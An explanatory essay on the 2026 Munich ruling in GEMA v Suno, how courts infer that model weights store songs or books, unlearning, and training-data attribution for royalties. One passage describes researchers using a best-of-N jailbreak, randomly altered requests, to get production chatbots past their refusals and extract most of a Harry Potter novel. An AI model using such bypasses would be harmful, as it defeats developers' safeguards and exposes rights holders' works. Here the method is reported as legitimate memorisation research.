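GEMA's suit against Suno involved all three acts. Munich Regional Court I (2026) decided it largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026. The dispute concerned the music, not the lyrics, of six songs, among them "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Neither side disputed that Suno had trained on them in the United States, after extracting the recordings from YouTube by getting around a measure that hinders downloads. Copies of the finished model were stored on servers in Germany.

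Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that the court made a separate order for each act and another against offering the model in Germany. The court applied US law to the training and rejected fair use, largely because this model, unlike those in the earlier American cases, had produced recognisable versions of the works. It applied German law to the storage and the outputs.

German law permits some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works for patterns and other information. The court accepted that this exception can cover the copies a developer makes while preparing a training set, but held that it does not cover a song retained in the weights, since keeping the song serves no further analysis. Suno had also lost the exception by bypassing YouTube's protection. Storage therefore matters more in a German claim than in a case like *ROSS*. A developer whose training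 copies were lawful could still be liable for what the weights retained.

### How the court inferred storage

Under German law, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the senses, directly or with a device. To decide whether the songs were fixed in the weights in this sense, the court reasoned from the model's outputs. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "Schlager" (German pop), but had specified nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The judges listened to the results, compared the scores and recognised the songs.

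They then ruled out other explanations. They reasoned that lyrics influence which syllables carry stress but do not fix the pitches, chords or tempo, since a composer can set the same words as a slow ballad or a fast dance track. They also considered the match too long and complex to be chance, and concluded that the music came from the model rather than from the prompt or luck.

The same chamber had reasoned this way in *GEMA v OpenAI*, its November 2025 ruling on the lyrics of nine German songs. According to an editors' headnote to that ruling (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025), a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt.

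GEMA did not have to identify where in the weights the songs were. The court accepted that the information might be spread across the whole model, much as an image is spread through some JPEG files. Component and parameter attribution played no part in the case, though they might seem the obvious evidence for a claim about weights.

### Suno's objections

Suno argued that its weights hold only learned patterns and have too little room for even 1 per cent of the training data. The court thought this irrelevant because GEMA had alleged that the model stored six songs, not the whole dataset. Suno trained on millions of recordings, and a model with room for only one recording in ten thousand could still hold a hundred out of every million, so a limit on its total capacity is weak evidence about whether it stored a particular hit.

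The court held that GEMA did not have to explain why the model would have kept these six works, but Suno's own submissions suggest a reason. Suno said that training data can contain several versions of a work, and that a model then learns the links between title, lyrics and music more strongly.

Suno also argued that copyright requires a definite, repeatable stored object, and that no "parameter player" exists to read one out of the weights. The judges replied that the music generator makes the songs audible. Suno pointed out that its training process discards detail, but MP3 compression does too, and the law treats an MP3 as a copy.

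GEMA answered that Suno's lyric filters came after the lawsuit and only affected outputs. A filter that blocks a song doesn't change the model's weights, so an investigator who fails to extract a work from a filtered service learns little about whether the weights store it.

Suno's request for expert evidence on whether the model had stored the songs deserved more consideration. The judges refused it, partly because they saw whether weights can be a reproduction as a legal question, and partly because Suno had described no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs. The legal question was theirs to answer, but an experiment could have tested whether lyrics and a genre can lead a model to produce a melody that was not in its training data.

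### What 176 prompts show

GEMA's side entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos" and between 4 and 124 times for the other songs. Each prompt returned two recordings. GEMA filed one recording per song and said it had picked the most striking of several infringing results. It did not submit the others, so nobody outside the case can work out the true success rate. If the filed recording was the only infringing result, which is the least favourable assumption for GEMA, the rate for "Atemlos" was 1 in 176 prompts.

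If each prompt succeeds independently with probability r, the chance of at least one hit in k prompts is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^k

With r = 1/176 and k = 176, this is 1 − (175/176)^176, or about 63 per cent. Someone who repeated the exercise would have a 37 per cent chance of getting no hits, and would need about 526 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one. The assumed rate is also uncertain, because one success in 176 attempts is statistically compatible with anything from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 32.

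What an ordinary user might experience varies greatly from song to song. The last column below shows the same formula's result for a user who enters the prompt ten times.

| Song | Identical prompts | Assumed rate | Chance of a hit in ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 1 in 176 | 5.5% |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 1 in 124 | 7.8% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 1 in 14 | 52% |
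| "Forever Young" | 12 | 1 in 12 | 58% |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 1 in 8 | 74% |
| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain) | 4 | 1 in 4 | 94% |

GEMA's claim under the right of making available failed because of these numbers. That right covers works that members of the public can access at a time they choose. The court held that a user who may need 176 attempts cannot choose when to access a work. GEMA had the burden of proof and had not filed the other outputs that might have shown a higher rate.

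GEMA won instead under the broader right of communication to the public, so the figure of 176 helped both sides, as PPC Land remarks. The court reasoned that Suno had 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024, so the songs reached a public even if only every 176th prompt produced one. The visitor count is not enough to show this, because the rate applies to people who paste in the full lyrics of "Atemlos", and nobody had established how many visitors did so. The court did have forum posts and YouTube tutorials about making cover versions this way, which suggest that some did.

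The low rate matters much less for the question of storage. As a rough illustration, suppose a melody has 40 notes with three plausible choices for each. That gives 3^40 possible melodies, or about 10^19. GEMA's 176 prompts produced 352 recordings, so the chance that one matched the original by accident would be around 3 in 10^17. If a listener would recognise the song in 10^12 of those melodies, the chance rises to about 3 in 100,000. Real composers favour some notes over others, so the true figure would be higher, perhaps much higher for a stock phrase. But choosing the best of 352 recordings can multiply the chance of an accidental match by 352 at most, which isn't nearly enough to explain a match to a whole song.

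### Were the prompts too generous?

The court called the prompts simple and open-ended. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* questions this description, because the prompts contained the complete lyrics, the style and the title, which largely define the song the user wants. Someone using the generator to write new music would almost certainly not prompt it that way.

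This is a fair criticism of any conclusion about ordinary use, and it bears on whether the user or the company should be held responsible for the output. The court held Suno responsible because the company had chosen the training data and designed the model. The criticism applies less to the finding on storage, because a prompt can identify a song without containing its tune, as a library catalogue number identifies a book without containing its text. GEMA claimed only the music, which was not in the prompt.

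Suno's better argument was that the lyrics narrowed the range of likely melodies. They fix the number of syllables and the pattern of stresses, it said, and so shape the rhythm and the contour of the melody. *Bob's Confetti* (Roh, Novack and colleagues, 2025), which the court cited, gave Suno's model nonsense words that imitated the sound and rhyme of real lyrics, and the model still produced music close to the original songs. So the sound of the words matters a great deal, but the experiment doesn't settle whether the sound leads the model to retrieve a stored melody or partly determines the melody by itself.

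Two controls could separate these possibilities. Suno could have entered the same lyrics in a version of the model trained without the song. GEMA, as an outsider, couldn't do that, but it could have entered the lyrics of songs released after Suno collected its data. If lyrics and genre were enough for the model to produce a song's melody, it should sometimes have produced the melodies of the new songs too. If it reproduced only the old ones, Suno's explanation would be very hard to defend.

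The ruling is a first-instance decision and can be appealed. On the day of the ruling, Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it disagreed and was considering its options, including an appeal (*Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*). OpenAI has appealed the earlier judgment to the Munich Higher Regional Court (GEMA, *Court rules in favour of music creators*).

### Why London found no copies

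In November 2025 the High Court of England and Wales found in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion do not store copies of training images. This ruling and the Munich ruling conflict less than PPC Land suggests when it presents them as two readings of the same technical question.

The rulings differ partly because the courts examined different models, works and evidence. During the trial, Getty dropped its claims about training because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and its claims about outputs because Stability had blocked the relevant prompts. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", namely the model. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy if making it had involved copying, even if the model retained no copy. Unlike GEMA in Munich, Getty did not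 ask the judge to infer from matching outputs that the model stored the works.

The judge in Getty's case held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and that the model's weights never had. If Getty had proved that the model could regenerate one of its photographs from a caption, the judge might have reached the opposite conclusion under the same test. Without matching outputs, the Munich court would have had no evidence to reason from.

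A finding about one set of works also doesn't establish the same for other works. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each one's caption. They recovered about a hundred near-copies. The model had evidently memorised some images, but only a very small share even of those it was most likely to memorise.

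There may still be a legal disagreement about when a model's weights contain a work. The Munich court held that a work is fixed in the weights if the model can recognisably reproduce it, even though nobody can identify which part of them holds it. The English judge described the weights as the product of learned patterns and features, which sounds like Suno's position, but memorisation had not been proven in her case. The appeal may clarify this. The Court of Appeal was due to hear it on 10 November 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). *Like Company v Google* may not help, since the Advocate General considered its questions about training hypothetical.

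### How much of a book can a model hold?

With a closed music service, an investigator can only enter prompts and count the hits. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the investigator can calculate the success rate directly. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. They move through a book in small steps, taking an excerpt of 100 tokens at each. They give the model the first 50 tokens and compute the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

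p = p(t51) × p(t52) × … × p(t100)

where each factor is the probability the model gives to the correct token after all the earlier ones. They can then report how much of the book lies in passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time.

For p to reach 0.5, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6 per cent on average. Even a passage that came out once in 176 attempts would require about 90 per cent per token. The calculation also answers a possible objection to the Munich court's reasoning. Almost any text has some probability under almost any language model, so the mere possibility that a model could produce a work proves nothing. To prove copying, the probability must be far higher than the model's general knowledge of language would explain.

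The results vary widely between books and models. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, against 4.4 per cent for an earlier Llama of similar size. The same model had memorised 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Cooper and colleagues later got Llama 3.1 70B to generate almost the whole Harry Potter novel from its first few words, but the results for most of the books they tested were closer to those for Kadrey's. Because a result for Harry Potter doesn't predict the result for an obscure novel, someone who wants to prove that a model stores a particular book has to test that book.

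Commercial chatbots have filters, can refuse requests, and don't usually reveal the probabilities needed for this calculation. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues used a two-phase method instead. They first asked each chatbot to continue a short passage from a book. If it refused, they tried many randomly altered versions of the request until it complied, a technique known as a best-of-N jailbreak. Once the chatbot had continued the passage, they repeatedly asked it to go on. They then measured the share of the book it had reproduced in long, nearly verbatim blocks.

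Researchers extracted 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3, both without a jailbreak. They extracted 95.8 per cent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but needed a jailbreak to do so. GPT-4.1 took many more attempts and produced 4.0 per cent before it refused to continue. The researchers used different settings for each of these 2025 models, so the percentages can't be used to rank the companies.

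The low extraction rate for GPT-4.1 may reflect its refusals more than its weights. Extraction from a guarded chatbot gives only a lower limit on how much text the model stores. The jailbreak doesn't supply the text of the book, so extracting a nearly complete novel with it is strong evidence that the model stored the text. It is weaker evidence that ordinary users receive infringing outputs, because few of them will try thousands of variations on a request.

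### Why an influence score proves neither copying nor storage

None of these cases has involved training-data attribution. A claimant might still consider using it, since a high influence score seems to show that a work contributed to the model.

A positive influence score doesn't show that the developer copied the work, because an investigator can calculate a score for a text the developer never had, by treating it as an example whose weight rises from zero. For instance, the training set of the toy model in the first section doesn't include an example E with x = (1,0) and a target of 6. Adding E would change w1 from 4 to the average of 4, 4 and 6, or about 4.67, and raise the output for (1,1) from 5 to about 5.67. E therefore has a positive influence on that output.

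A high score doesn't prove that a model has stored a work either. A grammar textbook might improve a model's German throughout without the model being able to recite a page of it. A low score doesn't rule out storage. A hit song that appears many times in a dataset is like the duplicate example A, whose leave-one-out effect was zero. But the repetition is a large part of what makes the song easy to extract, so the works that a model has memorised best may be those whose individual copies score lowest.

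One kind of influence does come close to measuring memorisation. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2020 to define it as the effect of an example on the model's performance on that same example:

mem(z) = Pr[correct on z, trained with z] − Pr[correct on z, trained without z]

Someone could use this measure to show that a model owed its knowledge of a song to the versions in its training data, by removing all of them before retraining. This is in effect the first of the two controls described above, and it would be a good answer to Suno's claim that the lyrics alone explained the outputs. If only one copy is removed, though, the measure has the same problem with duplicates. The Munich court did not require such a test. It asked whether the song was recognisably in the model, regardless of which copy it came from.

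### Taking a work out of the weights

Where a work is stored in the weights matters once a court orders its removal. The Munich injunction forbids Suno from storing the six songs in a model in Germany. An output filter would not satisfy that order, for the reason GEMA gave. Suno could withdraw the model, obtain a licence or train a new model without the songs. It might also try to delete them from the existing weights, which would cost far less than retraining if it worked.

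Finding the weights that hold the song may not show which weights to change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with simple facts, such as the city where a landmark stands. The researchers located each fact by activation patching in the denoising direction, then edited the weights of different layers to change the fact. Where patching located a fact had almost no bearing on which layer was best to edit.

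Patching identifies a place that carries the information, while an edit only has to change the answer, which it can do from several places. In the toy model, h1 and h2 carry x1, but changing w1, further along, alters the output just as well. This complicates an injunction against storage, because an edit that overrides the song at a later stage may stop the model from producing it while leaving most of the stored information where it was.

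Later studies give more mixed results. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for particular memorised passages. Several methods found neurons that helped produce a passage, but even the best picked out neurons that also helped produce other memorised passages, so deleting one passage risks damaging others.

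Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) were more successful in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They worked out which components look up a fact and edited only those, instead of choosing the components with the largest effect on the answer. After their edits, the fact was harder to recover by asking for it in another format or by retraining the model on it. So the way a model is analysed before the edit seems to matter, and the negative result of 2023 applies to one way of locating facts. The hand-made edit by Bushnaq and colleagues in 2026 also suggests this, although their model was tiny. None of these studies removed a complete song or novel from a large commercial model.

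A deletion can also look more complete than it is. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested methods that train a model to forget news articles and books while keeping its other abilities. The trained models retained on average 21 per cent of the material they were supposed to forget. When the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each, a routine step for making a model cheaper to run, the average rose to 83 per cent. The training had changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of the forgetting.

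A court that accepts an edited model as compliance should therefore want extraction tests on the edited weights with output filters off, and again after rounding the weights and training them further. Even if these tests fail to extract the work, the model may still contain it. Retraining without the work avoids having to locate it in the weights, provided the developer also finds and removes from the training data the live recordings, cover versions and re-uploads that contain the same song.

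## How is a training example's influence estimated, and how accurately?

Measuring an example's leave-one-out effect requires retraining the model without it, which is slow but possible for a small image classifier. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained a network on half of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled pictures, in 17 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, a separate run for each picture would take about ten days. A large language model can take months to train once, and its training data may include billions of documents, so researchers have to estimate influence without retraining for each document.

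### A formula in place of retraining

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the best-known estimate into machine learning from robust statistics. An influence function starts from a finished model and works out how its weights would shift if one example counted slightly less in training. It then extrapolates to complete removal:

estimated change in output if z is removed = ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

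The last factor, ∇L(z), is the gradient of the training loss on z. It measures how fast that loss would change with each weight. H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which describes how steeply the total training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H estimates how far z shifts the weights, because a weight shifts less if moving it would raise the loss on many other examples. The first factor, ∇f, converts the shift in the weights into a change in the output. Here f can also be a score for a whole behaviour, as in *Concept Influence* (2026).

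In the toy model, example E from the previous section has a target of 6, which moved w1 from 4 to 4.67. With squared error as the loss, E's gradient for w1 is 2 × (4.67 − 6), or −2.67. Each of the three examples that constrain w1 has a curvature of 2, for a total of 6, and the output rises one for one with w1. The formula therefore predicts that removing E lowers the output by 2.67/6, or 0.44. Retraining without E lowers it by 0.67. The formula underestimates the fall because H still includes E's curvature of 2, an error that usually matters little in a dataset of millions.

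Without E, the formula's estimate is worse. The model fits A, B and C exactly, so their loss gradients are zero and the formula gives all three a score of zero. Yet removing C lowers the output by 1. Even at a thousandth of its normal weight, C would keep w2 at 1, so a formula based on small changes in an example's weight does not capture the effect of removing C.

The main obstacle in a real network is the size of H, which has 10^18 entries for a model with a billion weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the calculation feasible for large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* by using EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature layer by layer.

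### Accurate estimates of something else

Before that, the method had a poor reputation. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found the estimates fairly accurate for small networks, often wrong for deep ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The derivation assumes that the data determine a single best set of weights and that training has reached it, but neural networks usually have many equally good sets, and developers often stop training early.

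Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates were accurate, but for a different quantity, which they called the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, a researcher adjusts the trained model to fit the chosen example less well, while penalising any change in its predictions on the training data and any movement of its weights. In tests on five networks that classified handwritten digits, influence estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with this quantity, but only −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch. Each network had only 20 deletions, so the individual figures are rough, but the contrast between the two ranges is clear.

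This is a good defence of influence functions as a tool for finding mislabelled data. It helps much less with a claim that an output would have been different if the developer had never used a certain book. That claim is about training without the book from the start, and the estimates did badly on that comparison.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) offer another defence of influence functions in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the effect of reweighting an example throughout a long training run, even when there is no single best set of weights. This brings influence functions closer to the legal counterfactual, though they then predict a shift in the range of models that training might produce.

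### Compressed gradients and saved checkpoints

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) avoids the huge curvature matrix by compressing the gradients. It treats the model as approximately linear near its trained weights, computes a gradient for each example, and multiplies it by a random matrix. This turns each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving how well any two gradients align. TRAK then applies a version of the influence formula to the short lists, averages the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data, and reduces small scores to zero. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that if the lists are too short, TRAK may fail to separate influential examples from unrelated ones.

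Other methods follow the training run. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes TracIn, which uses copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, TracIn multiplies the gradient for the training example by the gradient for the output and scales the product by the size of the training step. It then adds up the results across checkpoints. If the two gradients point the same way, a step that improved the model on the example also made the output more likely.

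Such formulas often assume a simpler training algorithm than the one developers use. Deng, Hu and colleagues corrected one of them for AdamW, the standard algorithm for modern models, in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026). They tested it by repeating training with one example left out of one step. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the correction raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the step size. For Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67. In tests on small image networks, the estimates were less accurate for examples used early in training, because the errors accumulate over the remaining steps.

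*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function exactly by working backwards through every step of a training run. This takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the investigator has to repeat it for each output.

### Fitted models and resemblance

For *Datamodels*, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. At 17 seconds each, this took about 59 days of processor time. For each test picture, they then fitted one score per training picture, so that the sum of the scores in a subset predicted the output of a network trained on that subset. The correlation between predicted and actual average outputs exceeded 0.99. For half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 training pictures chosen by score made the classifier get the test picture wrong. Duplicates cause the same problem here as for additive component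 scores. In the toy model, A and B would get two points each, although removing either one alone changes nothing.

Embedding similarity takes much less computation because it leaves out how the model was trained. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes to represent a text, picture or song. The investigator ranks the training items by how close their embeddings are to the output's embedding.

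| Method | What the investigator needs | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All the training data and the training procedure | Differences between runs are small or averaged out |
| Influence functions | Training examples and final weights | A small reduction in weight predicts complete removal |
| TRAK | Training examples and the weights of one or more models | The model is nearly linear around its trained weights |
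| TracIn | Training examples, checkpoints and step sizes | The formula matches the training algorithm |
| MAGIC | A complete, repeatable training run | Outputs change smoothly as examples gain or lose weight |
| Datamodels | All the training data and thousands of new models | The effects of examples add up |
| Embedding similarity | Training examples and a network that computes embeddings | Items that resemble the output influenced it |

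A novelist who suspects a commercial chatbot of using her book can measure how closely an output resembles the book, perhaps with an embedding network. She can't measure how the book ranks against the rest of the training data. Wührl and colleagues call attribution for language models "still largely unsolved", partly because commercial services don't disclose that data.

### How researchers check the estimates

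The usual test, which Park and colleagues named the linear datamodeling score, compares an attribution method's predictions with the outputs of retrained models. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record its output. They predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded outputs, so 1 means the method ranked the subsets correctly and 0 is what random guessing would give on average. Park and colleagues used 100 random halves of the data and averaged the outputs of five models trained on each.

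Suppose there are only five subsets, with these results:

| Subset | Predicted output | Actual output | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 21 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 19 | 5 | 4 |

With m subsets and a difference d between the two ranks of each, the score is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

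This looks like a good result, although the predictions are between 38 and 120 times too small. The score depends only on order.

The score is also a poor test for widely repeated material because it uses random subsets. If thousands of training pictures share a style, a random half still contains many of them, so the output barely changes. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) warns that the score can therefore understate the relevance of such pictures.

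### Scores against retrained models

MAGIC's predictions have come close to a perfect rank correlation with the results of retraining. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 and retrained the networks, the correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the networks' outputs was 0.96. The better of two older methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the older methods did no better than guessing.

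The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK, which estimates an average over many training runs, because this test measured effects in a single run with every random choice held fixed. MAGIC's accuracy also fell as the researchers removed more data. The language tests involved fine-tuning, so they don't show how well MAGIC would work on all of the initial training of a commercial chatbot.

Influence estimates for image generators have a further source of error. Many of these models learn to remove random noise from pictures, and *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) explains that even calculating the loss on one picture requires averaging over many noise samples.

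### Finding sources that researchers planted

Computing the linear datamodeling score requires hundreds of training runs, so *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution methods for language models on practical tasks. In one task, the methods had to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations used for fine-tuning. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random ranking about 0.01. On Llama 3.1 8B, a gradient method called LESS scored 0.63 and embedding similarity scored 0.99.

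The researchers then added safe refusals of toxic requests to the ordinary data. These resembled the unsafe examples in style but not in intent. LESS's score fell to 0.37 and embedding similarity's to 0.59. WildGuard, a classifier that only judges whether a text is harmful, slipped from 0.83 to 0.82. Someone who only wants to remove harmful texts may therefore do better without attribution.

Another task tested how well the methods found the documents behind a fact the model had learned, after the researchers had altered names so that the wording no longer overlapped. The best gradient method and embedding similarity each placed 63 per cent of the supporting documents in their top 50. Keyword search found 31 per cent, and no method was best on every task.

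Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated why such methods fail. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the documents they had written. When one document taught each fact, TRAK found the right one about 90 per cent of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, it found fewer than 10 per cent of them, and EK-FAC's rate fell from 70 to 45 per cent. The result is worrying for attribution in news and popular culture, where many documents repeat the same information.

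Existing methods did poorly partly because the usual loss gradient almost vanishes for words the model has learned well, which is also why every example in the toy model scored zero. The gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the word. Yu and colleagues used a loss whose gradient lacks that factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. Across several methods, these changes raised the share of correct documents that were found by 35 to 72 percentage points. On an older benchmark, the new loss improved predictions of retraining by a factor of up to 4.9. Existing methods' low scores may therefore reflect fixable design choices as well as the limits of attribution.

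### Can resemblance stand in for influence?

Embedding similarity found the unsafe examples almost perfectly in *DATE-LM*, but did poorly throughout the tests by Yu and colleagues, who deliberately worded their questions differently from every training document. Keyword search did well in those tests because each invented fact contained distinctive terms, but did badly in *DATE-LM* once the researchers had altered the names. Both methods succeed when the influential documents happen to share the feature being compared, so success on one benchmark is weak evidence that a method will work in another dispute.

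In music, resemblance also depends on which features the embedding network detects. *ARIA* (2026) found that different networks bring out different musical aspects. For the same generator and training data, a network sensitive to instrumentation and one sensitive to melody could rank different songs first. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which similarity matched estimated influence poorly on average. The two agreed on the most influential pieces, so similarity may still help produce a shortlist. But some similar pieces had a negative influence, meaning that training on them made the output less likely.

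Gradient methods can rank a song highly for a particular melody because they rank it highly for nearly every output. Han and colleagues fine-tuned two music generators, each in two sizes, on 30,000 ten-second segments and applied six attribution methods. In every case, part of the scores was common to all the outputs. Earlier studies trace this to segments with unusually large gradients, such as outliers that the model predicts badly. *ARIA* also found that some methods returned nearly the same tracks whatever the output.

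To separate these effects, Han and colleagues subtract each segment's average score over all outputs, and then its average over a cluster of related outputs. The remainder is specific to one output. They tested each part by removing the 3,000 highest-scoring segments and fine-tuning again, so their evidence is about large groups of segments, not single songs. In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) used music they had added during fine-tuning to test attribution methods that work without access to a generator's internals. The methods' accuracy varied substantially with the type of prompt, the amount of data and other settings.

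### One work and one output

Even a perfect method would face a problem with randomness. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between runs

Better attribution can reduce only the first part. The second comes from chance and would remain even if the investigator knew every work's average effect.

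Suppose that leaving out a song lowers some measure of an output by 1 point on average, and that repeated runs on the same data vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between one model trained with the song and one trained without it would then be mostly random variation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the song's effect at the 5 per cent significance level, an investigator would need about 1,600 training runs with the song and 1,600 without it.

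Averaging over retrained models can also hide an important effect. In a small experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one data point hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more from one retrained model to another. Whether that point counts as influential depends on whether the claim is about the usual output or the chance of an unusual one.

MAGIC deals with randomness by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so there is a definite answer to what this model would have done without a song. But the answer applies to one training run, and the song might have had a different effect if the same data had arrived in another order. An outsider also can't repeat the run without the developer's code, data and records.

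An expert can defend a claim about how a song changes the typical output of models trained in a certain way. If the training run can be repeated, the expert can also defend a claim about the song's effect on one particular model. Neither claim shows that the song alone caused a particular melody.

### Why a ranking can be useful when a percentage is not

A ranking can guide an investigation even if its scores are on the wrong scale. Jiao and colleagues took the 30 examples that LESS had ranked as most harmful and tested whether they mattered by removing them and retraining the model, which became safer. A ranking still has to be accurate near the top, and in music the scores common to all outputs make the top less accurate.

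A claim that a work raised the probability of an output by 3 per cent also requires an estimate with the correct scale. Ilyas and Engstrom found that predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude, and had to rescale the predictions before plotting them beside the true values.

A royalty scheme might require a claim that a work supplied 3 per cent of the total influence. An error that multiplies every score by the same number wouldn't change that share, but the treatment of negative scores could. If three songs score 3, 2 and −4, their total is 1, so the first song's share is 300 per cent. Ignoring the negative score makes the share 60 per cent, and counting it as positive makes it 33 per cent. The first song ranks above the second in all three cases.

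*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try different methods until one supports the claim they want to make. Retraining can expose a bad ranking, because removing the top-ranked works should change the output more than removing random ones. It can't be used to choose between 60 and 33 per cent, because both figures come from the same scores and differ only in the rule for dividing them.

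## Can influence estimates decide who gets paid?

A copyright owner may receive money from an AI company as compensation, as a licence fee or as a share of revenue. Compensation makes up for an unlawful act, so the owner must usually show that the company infringed the copyright. A licence fee buys permission, and the two sides agree on its size. A revenue share divides continuing income among the people who contributed to it, which requires a rule for how much each gets.

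Influence estimates matter most for revenue shares. A company can owe compensation for copying a book that had no effect on its model, and it can negotiate a licence without measuring influence. But a music service that promises to share its income with a million songwriters needs a way to divide the money, and several researchers and companies want to divide it by influence.

### A royalty for every generated song

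*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme called Generative Content ID, adapted from YouTube's Content ID, which recognises a copyrighted song in somebody's video and directs revenue from the video to the song's owner. A generated song usually contains no recording for software to recognise, so the scheme pays for influence instead. The music-generation service pools its income from subscriptions, advertising and licences. For each generated song, it estimates how much each training piece raised the song's probability. It then multiplies these scores by how often people played or licensed the song, and pays the owners accordingly.

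The score is a leave-one-out effect, measured on the logarithm of the probability:

I(m, s) = log P(s, trained with m) − log P(s, trained without m)

where m is the training piece and s the generated song. If leaving out m would lower the probability of one note from 0.5 to 0.4, that note adds log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22, to the score. With logarithms, the scores of the notes add up to the score of the passage, so if an advertiser uses only the chorus, the service can score only the chorus. Deng and colleagues estimate the scores with LoGra, a version of the influence function that compresses the gradients.

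They tested the scheme on two models that generate notes rather than audio. One was trained on 5,000 excerpts of piano performances, mostly classical, and the other on 28,000 excerpts from transcribed pop songs. When they removed random groups of excerpts and retrained, the rank correlation between LoGra's predictions and the actual effects was 0.35 for the piano model and 0.41 for the pop model. The scores clearly have some predictive value, but even at a correlation of 0.41, the predicted ranking accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation in the actual one. The test also measured the effects of groups of excerpts rather than individual ones. These results are weak evidence for paying one songwriter twice as much as another.

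Musical similarity was a much worse predictor of the effects of retraining. On the pop model, three measures of similarity had correlations of 0.01 to 0.07 with those effects. Human listeners, who rated pairs of pieces from 1 to 5, mostly agreed with the similarity software. Deng and colleagues then removed training pieces that had high influence scores but sounded little like the output. The retrained model was less likely to produce that output than after random removals. A scheme that based payment on how similar pieces sound would miss the composers of these high-influence pieces.

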